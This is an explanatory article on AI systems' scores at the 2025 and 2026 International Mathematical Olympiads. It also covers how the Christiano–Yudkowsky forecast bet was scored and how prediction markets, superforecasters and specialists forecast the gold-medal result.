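The news agency AFP reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that both companies had to submit their solutions within a time limit. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules also prohibited human intervention, and the solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading. *Premieră mondială* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, also describes both scores as officially graded.

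AFP quotes the companies but nobody from the IMO. In 2025, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, commented publicly on Google's score, calling the proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025). The public evidence for Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's claims is weaker, though the organisers could easily expose a false claim about official grading.

Other results make the perfect scores easier to believe. The most detailed comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model whose training data ended in May, two months before the exam. Anthropic told the model to write a rigorous proof, limited its output to 256,000 tokens, and gave it no tools or scaffold. The model wrote four solutions to each problem. If an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic repeated it with a lower thinking-effort setting, as it did for one of the 24 solutions.

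Three models graded the solutions against marking schemes that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against public solutions. A proof passed only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, which matters because two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had graded the 2026 USAMO too generously. Anthropic had chosen the solutions for the experts in advance, and they gave each one 7 points.

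Those six human-marked proofs are solid evidence for a score of 42, but weaker evidence of near-perfect reliability. A model that succeeded on 90% of attempts would get six out of six 53% of the time, but 24 out of 24 only 8% of the time. The stronger evidence of reliability therefore still depends on how accurate the model graders were.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, also gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. According to Jurnalul, the graders were AI agents based on Claude. Das concluded that the frontier of AI "has officially moved well past IMO math".

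### Where the exam still separates systems

The company behind the coding tool Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and reported the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Two models graded each proof without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements. The table also gives the students' median score on each problem.

| Model | Total | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Price of best run |
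|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | $2.39 |
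| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | $0.23 |
| Median student | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | |

These totals overstate the models' performance. Cline made several attempts and kept each model's best score on every problem, so a total can combine parts of different runs, and the prices leave out the other attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point above the gold cutoff under these rules, and no human marked its answers. "Gold for 12 cents" is therefore generous, though even a few dollars would be cheap. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues paid $108 for a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro that averaged 13 points on that year's exam.

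Kimi K3's scores show how uncertain such figures are. Das gave it 42 points and Cline gave it 35 on the same six problems, both counting its best attempts. The two tests used different graders and different software around the model, and either could account for the gap. A one-point difference, such as that between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, is therefore no evidence that one model is better than the other.

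The exam still separates small or cheap models from the strongest ones, mostly through Problems 2, 3 and 6. It can't rank the strongest models, because several already score at or near the maximum of 42. Those models differ in cost, reliability and the quality of their writing, but none of these affects the score.

The 2026 results also fill much of the gap that Burnham complained about. Half of the students scored 0 on Problem 3 and 0 on Problem 6, yet Opus 5 solved both, so language models can now solve problems that most IMO contestants can't. A total score of 42 doesn't show whether they solve them creatively. Burnham's test for creativity was to read the proofs and see whether they relied on a new idea or on sheer persistence.

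Anthropic already reports scores on harder tests alongside the IMO. One is ArXivMath, which the MathArena group compiles from the abstracts of new research papers. Its June 2026 edition had 49 problems. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.0%. With so few problems, the gap between the first two is too small to show which is better. Another test is RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level problems. Both tests are graded only on final answers, so neither requires the proofs that made the IMO difficult for language models.

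## The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed in public about whether an AI would reach IMO gold by 2025. Christiano's final estimate was an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. People usually call this a bet, although no money was involved and neither man said gold was more likely than not. They hoped the result would show whose view of AI progress was more accurate.

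### From takeoff to olympiad problems

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually. If many people are working on a task, he expects mediocre systems to come before excellent ones, including when the task is AI research itself. Yudkowsky thinks abilities can rise sharply once a system passes some threshold, as he believes they did when humans evolved, and that earlier trends may give little warning. MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published a long conversation between them on 22 November. It begins with Yudkowsky's live responses to Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds".

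Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test that would finish in time. Yudkowsky named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

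A bet on theorem proving could be settled sooner. Yudkowsky suspected that progress depended on a trick no one had found yet, comparable to the neural-network-guided search that made the Go program AlphaGo possible. He said he wouldn't be surprised if a machine won the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance. Another participant mentioned that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a win by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and doubled it to get his 16%. Christiano then gave a win by the end of 2025 less than a 4% chance.

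Christiano, who had been at the 2008 IMO, reviewed the exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem prover taking each one. He judged a gold unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in two. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the narrower claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem on one of the exams.

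In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a formal prover that had solved two IMO problems, Christiano restated these forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They covered the 2022 to 2025 exams and any AI built before the exam it took. Yudkowsky gave no probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

### What one bit means

Christiano measured the stakes in bits. Suppose that an observer trusts both forecasters equally. After the event, the observer multiplies the trust in each by the probability that he gave to what happened. A gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, because he had given it twice the probability. Each doubling counts as one bit:

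log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky.

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain, but only a little, because both men had thought this the likelier outcome:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano.

An observer who started at 50:50 between Christiano and Yudkowsky would move to about 67:33 in Yudkowsky's favour if an AI won gold, and to about 52:48 in Christiano's favour if none did. Christiano would need nearly eight such wins to make up for one loss.

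The terms were still fair to both men by their own estimates. Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits on average at his probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky about 0.05 bits at his probability of 16%. The break-even probability is 11.6%.

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if an AI won gold, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance. A forecast of 30% would have gained Yudkowsky about 1.9 bits if an AI won gold and lost him about 0.4 bits otherwise. Yudkowsky didn't raise his forecast, so Christiano emailed him and said he would treat it as exactly 16%.

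One reader objected that one bit was far too much, since neither man had studied the question for long. The reader proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 (0.07 bits) after a gold, instead of by 2, and also wanted to give more credit for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025.

Christiano replied that the larger figure follows if one treats the two men as competing experts and updates on their stated probabilities. But he agreed that observers had good reasons to update less, because they already had other evidence about both men, and because comparing "Paul thinking for a few hours" with Yudkowsky thinking for a few hours is a noisy test of their wider views. He kept the one bit in the post as the score, but moved the advice about doubling anyone's weight to a footnote and called it unreasonable as a prescription.

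The objection seems right to readers who care about method, because the arithmetic measures how good the two probabilities were, and Yudkowsky got his by doubling someone else's.

### Checking the terms against July 2025

The original forecasts used the Grand Challenge's conditions, which left several things open. Yudkowsky had immediately objected to the requirement that the system be open source, and Christiano didn't care about it. In a 2025 comment written before that year's exam, Christiano explained how he would judge the outcome. He posted it on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Manifold's prediction market about the bet. The table compares his main conditions with the two July results.

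| Christiano's condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A credible public announcement | 19 July | 21 July |
| Formal or prose proofs, with one final proof per problem | Met, in prose | Met, in prose |
| Enough complete solutions for gold, with no partial credit | Met: five, worth 35 points | Met: five, worth 35 points |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Met, according to the company | Met, according to the company |
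| A system chosen before the exam and not adjusted afterwards | No public record, but no sign of a breach | No public record, but no sign of a breach |

The last condition is the hardest to check. Christiano wanted the software written, the computers in place and the settings chosen before anyone saw the problems. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report the one that won, but a single system could split its computing power among a hundred approaches and select a proof automatically. This rule allowed the kind of parallel work both companies described. If a company made its attempt within a week of the exam, and nothing suggested it had adjusted the system after a failure, Christiano would give it the benefit of the doubt. Both companies announced their results within that week.

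Google's general hints and collection of solutions don't break these terms, as long as the company chose them before the exam. The Grand Challenge also banned internet use, and Willison writes that neither company's model had access to the internet or tools.

Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and said he didn't want to quibble over 6 points versus 7. This mattered because both models finished exactly at the cutoff, and OpenAI had hired its own graders. Since both sets of proofs are public and nobody has found a serious gap, the grading meets his standard.

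Christiano had also decided in advance how to treat vague claims about time. Suppose a company reports solving Problem 4 instantly and Problem 5 in two hours, but doesn't say how long it spent failing at Problem 6. Christiano would assume that it had allotted 2.25 of the 4.5 hours to each of Problems 5 and 6, so he would count Problem 5 if it took two hours but not if it took three. If a company gave no times, he would ask for them. If he got no answer and the system was one that benefits from huge amounts of computation, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit.

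These rules exclude some of the other 2025 results. ByteDance's Lean system took days. Harmonic published no solving times for its system, so it would have had to supply them for its result to count. Huang and Yang's first solutions with Gemini 2.5 Pro used hints written for particular problems, and Christiano had ruled out that kind of adjustment after the exam. Yudkowsky needed only one success, and two other results qualified.

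There had also been a dispute about the deadline. In 2021, Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the exam. Some traders thought a model that solved an older exam should count. In another comment on Manifold, Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 IMO. He later added that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if models had been free to attempt that exam until December. The July results made the difference irrelevant.

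### Did anyone concede?

Christiano appears to have conceded, though the evidence is second-hand. The Manifold market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter later reported under Christiano's post that it had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", but didn't quote him. Yudkowsky, who was on the winning side, had written on Manifold before the exam that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled, and hopefully to write it up.

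The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) argues that the result was not clear-cut, because Christiano mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. This is true of his 4% forecast, but he made the 8% forecast separately and agreed in advance to score it, so the unsolved problem doesn't make that forecast more accurate.

AlphaProof solved Problem 6 in 2024, but this did not count as solving the hardest problem, the event given a 4% chance. To avoid arguments, Christiano had defined the hardest problem by a rule. It was normally Problem 6, but Problem 3 took its place if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, so the rule selected Problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. Chen also rates Problem 3 as the harder of the two. In 2025 the rule selected Problem 6, a tiling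 problem that no system solved.

Readers had disagreed in 2022 about whether an AI was less likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold. One argued that the hardest problem might be easier for a machine, since the people who choose the problems don't try to make them hard for machines. A suitable Lean tactic would solve Problem 3 of 2005, an inequality, in one line. Christiano admitted that this might be a problem for his forecast. He guessed that there was a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. That route alone gives a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had forecast for solving the hardest problem by any method.

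Another reader, an IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, argued the opposite. The reader wrote that on an exam like the 2015 IMO, a specialised AI might get 35 points without coming close to solving Problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, two models got 35 points and failed to solve that year's Problem 6, which was also combinatorics, although they weren't the specialised solvers the reader had in mind.

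### The route Christiano expected

Christiano had mainly worried about a fairly traditional theorem prover. He mentioned gpt-f, an OpenAI system in which a language model suggests steps of a formal proof. He thought such a prover might solve Problems 1 and 4, as well as geometry problems, inequalities in three variables, and equations whose unknowns are functions or whole numbers. It could then win gold in a year when the cutoff was 28 points or less, because four solutions would be enough. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that each need their own idea.

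In 2024, Google DeepMind's two systems solved every problem except those in combinatorics, but they finished one point short of gold and AlphaProof ran far beyond the time limit. Christiano called the 2024 result "a pretty good match" for his expectations and estimated that such a performance would win gold in 10 to 20% of years.

At that rate, the probability of at least one suitable year in four exams was 34 to 59%. His 8% therefore reflected mostly his doubt that anyone would have a strong enough prover in such a year. No suitable year came, because the cutoff never fell below 29 from 2022 to 2025. The cutoff of 24 in 2021, just before the forecasts began, would have been low enough.

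Language models writing prose won the gold, in the year with the highest gold cutoff of the four years. Christiano was wrong about the kind of system that would reach gold first, but his view of the problems was more accurate. The models solved the easy combinatorics problem and failed on the hard one. He had written in 2022 that a machine might get "a very lucky break" in a year that required five solutions. The 2025 exam was such a break, because it had five approachable problems and one very hard one.

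Yudkowsky's guess about the missing trick had a similar result. He had thought someone might adapt the search method of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, to mathematics. AlphaProof used this approach and reached silver-medal level.

### Gradual or abrupt?

Before the result, Christiano had listed what a gold would change in his own views:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, might rise from 25% to 40%.
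- His probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid leap to far more powerful AI, might rise from 30% to 50%.
- He would take more seriously Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and suspect that his own error bars were too narrow.

The second update is surprisingly large. Moving from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff requires an event that is about 2.3 times as probable if takeoff will be hard as it is otherwise. If the event's overall probability is 8%, that means roughly 13% with a hard takeoff and 6% without one. It is hard to see why an exam result would be so much more likely in one case than in the other, and Christiano gave reasons for doubt in the same post. He said the forecast mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there would be weak evidence about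 progress in crowded fields. He also said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

By 2025, however, the field was crowded, so the result is somewhat better evidence about gradual progress than Christiano had expected. Several facts favour his side. Google DeepMind had missed gold by one point a year earlier. OpenAI and Google then reached the same score within days of each other, using different methods, which Noam Brown of OpenAI took as a sign that many research directions were open. A single missing trick would more naturally have given one company a lead. Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, which also suggests steady progress. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI listed a sequence of tests that AI had mastered, ending with the IMO, whose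 problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes respectively. This sequence fits steady progress too, though Wei picked the tests after the fact.

The evidence for a jump comes from proofs written in prose. In spring the best public language models failed most problems on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and in July two unreleased models each wrote five complete proofs. Part of that gap comes from comparing public models with unreleased ones, but people inside OpenAI were surprised too, as Brown said at the time. Wei told Sequoia Capital that in his first week at OpenAI he had thought a gold in 2025 really unlikely.

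Shortly before the exam, Christiano judged that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is fast but within his range, and an event he gave 8% should lie only slightly beyond the 90th percentile. He also admitted that his first forecasts had been far too low for a reason unrelated to AI. He had raised them within a week just by looking at old problems and medal cutoffs, and he thought that a wish to stay consistent had still kept the final figure down.

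The bet does not test the disagreement that matters most to the two men, which is how fast AI will improve once it does most of the work of improving AI. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how much warning he expected before a result like this, and suggested that nobody can reliably rule out a development more than about two years ahead. Christiano answered that he would become less confident as machines got closer. People following formal provers had a year's notice from the silver-medal score, while those following language models had a few months.

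## What markets, panels and specialists forecast

Christiano's 8% was close to what a larger group of specialists thought in 2022. That year the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Some were experts on the topics in question. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

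| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The IMO result was the biggest surprise for both groups. The experts did better on all four outcomes, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate elsewhere. For example, machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the experts' was 600,000.

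Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule would have helped much with the IMO, because the first would have predicted no gold and in 2022 there was barely a trend for the second to extend.

The organisers also compared how accurately people forecast the near future with their views about risks to humanity by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. Forecasting the IMO result accurately therefore doesn't make someone more credible on human extinction.

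### The Manifold market

Traders on Manifold were more optimistic than either group. A reader of Christiano's 2022 post had created a play-money market there on Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky. A commenter on the post reported betting the market's probability down from 58% to 40%, still well above Yudkowsky's 16%.

After Google DeepMind's silver-medal score in July 2024, the market probability of gold was about 69%. By January 2025 it had passed 80% and reached as high as 85%. A trader on Manifold explained that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had opened a second route to gold, because its successor might succeed even if AlphaProof didn't. Another trader called the outcome "overdetermined" and expected a couple of companies to achieve it. Sceptics replied that there had been no news of AlphaProof since July 2024, and that o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs.

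Then the price fell. On 12 July 2025, three days before the exam, Manifold showed 45%, with about 2,900 traders.

Christiano's ruling that only the 2025 exam would count explains at most part of the fall. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had always required the 2025 exam, along with the students' time limits, no internet access and a published result within a month. Its price also fell, from 77% with 52 traders in an early copy of the market to 69% with 142 traders, 52% with 216 and 43% with 329.

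The low scores on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) seem to have mattered more. In spring, traders on Manifold cited Petrov and colleagues' finding that leading language models scored below 5%. One added that such models were "never the most likely avenue" to gold. Others worried that the organisers would choose problems that were hard for AI, or that no company would put much effort into the exam.

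But while the price fell, Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Deep Think did much better on the same USAMO problems. Public models were also a poor guide to what a company could do privately with far more inference compute. A Manifold trader had made this point months earlier about o3-mini's weak results, arguing that OpenAI wouldn't restrict itself so tightly in a serious attempt.

Accounts of the price in the last days differ. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* put it at around 40% just before the announcement on 19 July. In another forum discussion, someone recalled it falling from 50% to about 26% within a week because nobody had reported an attempt. That fall would be justified only if silence were almost three times as likely if no company had succeeded as if one had. It probably wasn't, because the exam had ended only on 16 July and the IMO had asked the companies working with it to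 hold back their results, though traders may not have known that.

The market resolved to yes, according to the commenter who reported Christiano's confirmation. Several copies carry the label "resolved Dec 9, N/A", which refers to the cancellation of a parallel version that Manifold ran for cash prizes. A copy from 31 January 2025 already shows the label, so that version must have been cancelled in December 2024 or earlier, before the exam. The play-money market was still open in July 2025.

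### How wording changed the event

Someone who correctly predicted a gold-level score could still lose money on it. Polymarket ran a real-money market on whether any AI would get an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025, with the websites of the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources. Struct, a site that lists the trades, shows 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. In the last trades, Yes shares cost a tenth of a cent and No shares cost 99.9 cents. Struct's listing doesn't include the official ruling, but at those prices the market almost certainly resolved to No.

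That outcome follows from the choice of sources, because both prizes require openness and the July models were proprietary. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind both hit IMO gold-medal math performance* (2025) noted at the time that neither result met the official criteria for an AI gold medal. Polymarket nevertheless named the same two websites when it asked the question again for the following year. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes shares trading at 82 cents, although even a perfect score by a proprietary model could fail to qualify for the same reason.

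Kalshi also ran a real-money market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which required verification from the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets. In January 2023, Buzzard had described that committee as inactive. In spring 2025, a share that paid $1 if the market resolved Yes cost about 30 cents.

A commenter on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets required the system to be open source. If both prices were right, a gold-level system had about a 43% chance of also meeting the real-money markets' rules. Averaging the two prices to 50% would have combined forecasts of different events.

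Metaculus also asked narrower questions. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median answer of 2026 from 284 forecasters in March 2025, with the middle half of the forecast between 2025 and 2028. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had only 15 forecasters and a median of 21 November 2025. The models that reached gold level in July were neither open-source nor publicly available, so their success doesn't show that these forecasts were too late.

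The liveliest dispute was over public access. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) asked whether some members of the public could use an existing model to produce gold-level solutions once the problems were online. Outside safety testers would have counted as the public, but Google employees using AlphaProof would not. The market's creator resolved it to no on 29 July, citing the MathArena test, in which no public model came close to gold.

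A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just reported five solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro using their scaffold. The creator answered that the model had received hints, and that people who already know the solutions can easily slip information into their prompts. As a better test, he offered to pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won if the same models, with the same prompts, reached gold or close to it on the 2026 exam, which he thought "extraordinarily unlikely".

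The test was well designed because nobody could tailor the prompts to problems that didn't exist yet. His confidence looks less justified, because the scaffold later did well on a new university contest.

The same dispute affected Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. An early copy on Manifold shows a price of 12%, which later fell to 5%. One trader, who admitted to having bet on the answer, argued that an older model should be disqualified if its scaffold, the software around it, was released after the exam. The rules set a deadline for making the model public but did not specify whether it also applied to the scaffold.

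At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only a gold before the end of 2025. It resolved yes for the IMO.

### What specialists expected

Burnham's forecast for Epoch AI was unusual because it treated formal provers and language models separately:

| Event at the 2025 IMO | Burnham's probability |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google publishes its results | 70% |
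| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% |
| A language model solves three problems, for bronze or silver | 60% |
| A language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% |

He thought AlphaProof had been a bit unlucky in 2024, when it faced two hard combinatorics problems. By his count, only three of the previous ten exams had contained two that hard. With at most one such problem in 2025, he expected AlphaProof to solve most of the others by brute force. He extrapolated language models' performance from their USAMO results.

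Google published no AlphaProof result for 2025, so nobody can score Burnham's 70% forecast. Burnham had anticipated that Google might publish nothing, or might publish only an impressive result. If AlphaProof had a 70% chance of gold, and Google published every gold but only half of the failures, a published result would have an 82% chance of being gold. Burnham said his figure was an estimate of what Google's best system of this kind could do, whether or not Google published the result, and was therefore probably too low as a forecast of published results.

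The exam turned out to be the kind he had in mind, and Harmonic's Lean system solved five of its problems. It was therefore reasonable to expect AlphaProof to win gold, although it never did.

Burnham was right that a language model would solve at least three problems, but two models solved five. The event he gave a 5% chance also happened, because they solved Problem 3. That problem was unusually easy, and a commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* put the chance of such an easy Problem 3 at 8%. If a language model had, say, a 60% chance of solving an easy Problem 3, the chance that it would get one and solve it was about 5%, which is Burnham's whole estimate. He had left almost no room for a model that could solve a Problem 3 of normal difficulty.

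People inside the companies were not much more confident. In 2021 Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's effort, forecast that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. His post is only about that short-answer benchmark, though TBPN Digest reports it as a prediction that AI wouldn't beat the IMO by then. When Wei joined OpenAI, he still doubted that AI would win gold in 2025.

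Wei told Sequoia Capital that by the time of the exam his team felt it had "a strong shot" but not a certain one. He thought the result would depend on the mix of problems, since the model was much better at some kinds than others. Sheryl Hsu recalled that a month or two before the exam, the model still had to improve quite a bit.

About two months before the exam, Noam Brown offered to bet a colleague that OpenAI would get gold. The colleague said there was no chance and that he would gladly give two-to-one odds, losing two dollars if the model reached gold and winning one if it didn't. He must therefore have put the probability below a third. He declined the bet only because betting against the team seemed like bad vibes. Manifold's main market stood at 45% just before the exam, so the insider's forecast was further from the outcome than the traders' was.

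Thang Luong, who led the Gemini effort at Google DeepMind, had reportedly told executives to expect bronze or silver. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from TBPN Digest, the same summary that misstates Wei's forecast. It also mentions an IMO gold medallist at Brown University and Google DeepMind who thought problems like the 2025 Problem 6 would stump AI for "at least another decade". A year later, several systems got full marks on the 2026 exam, including its Problem 6, although that problem may have needed a different kind of idea from the 2025 one.

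After GPT-4 came out, a forum user bet Michael Vassar on Twitter that an AI would win IMO gold. The user took most of the terms from a Metaculus question but dropped the open-source condition. The system had to take the most recent IMO, so that it couldn't have trained on the solutions. The July 2025 results met those terms.

The forum user bet on the medal because they thought a proper search, like AlphaZero's, would make language models far better at mathematics. They argued that the models already had good intuitions but wrote out one line of reasoning at a time and threw everything away when it failed. AlphaProof was built on the same idea about search, but neither company has described how its July model explored several lines of thought at once, so it's unclear whether the bettor was right about search as well as the medal.

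### Date, score and method

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament and the younger Wei put the date too late. Burnham's forecast of the language models' score was too low, and so was Luong's if the report is accurate. Burnham did name Deep Think as the model most likely to do well. Burnham and Christiano also missed on the method, as both thought the most likely outcome was that a formal system would win the gold.

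A market price doesn't show whether traders were wrong about the method. A trader who bought Yes because of AlphaProof made the same profit as one who expected a language model to succeed. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* pointed out that many forecasts had not distinguished between the two methods. Suppose one forecaster gives formal systems a 70% chance of gold and prose systems 3%, while another gives each 20%. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the first forecaster's total is 71% and the second's is 36%. When a prose system wins gold, the first forecaster scores better, although the second gave the successful method almost seven times the probability.

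The result also can't show who was well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 8% happen about 8% of the time, and a single exam can't reveal a frequency. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see about one in every 12 or 13 such events happen, and this could have been one of them.

People also remember the forecasts that went most wrong. If each of the tournament's 38 resolved questions had one possible outcome with a true probability of 2.3%, and these outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 59%. The superforecasters' miss on the IMO would then not be remarkable by itself.

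Their four misses on AI are stronger evidence, because all were in the same direction. Multiplying each group's four probabilities favours the experts by about 65 to 1. The real evidence is much weaker than that, because the calculation treats the four results as independent when faster progress in language models drove them all.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.
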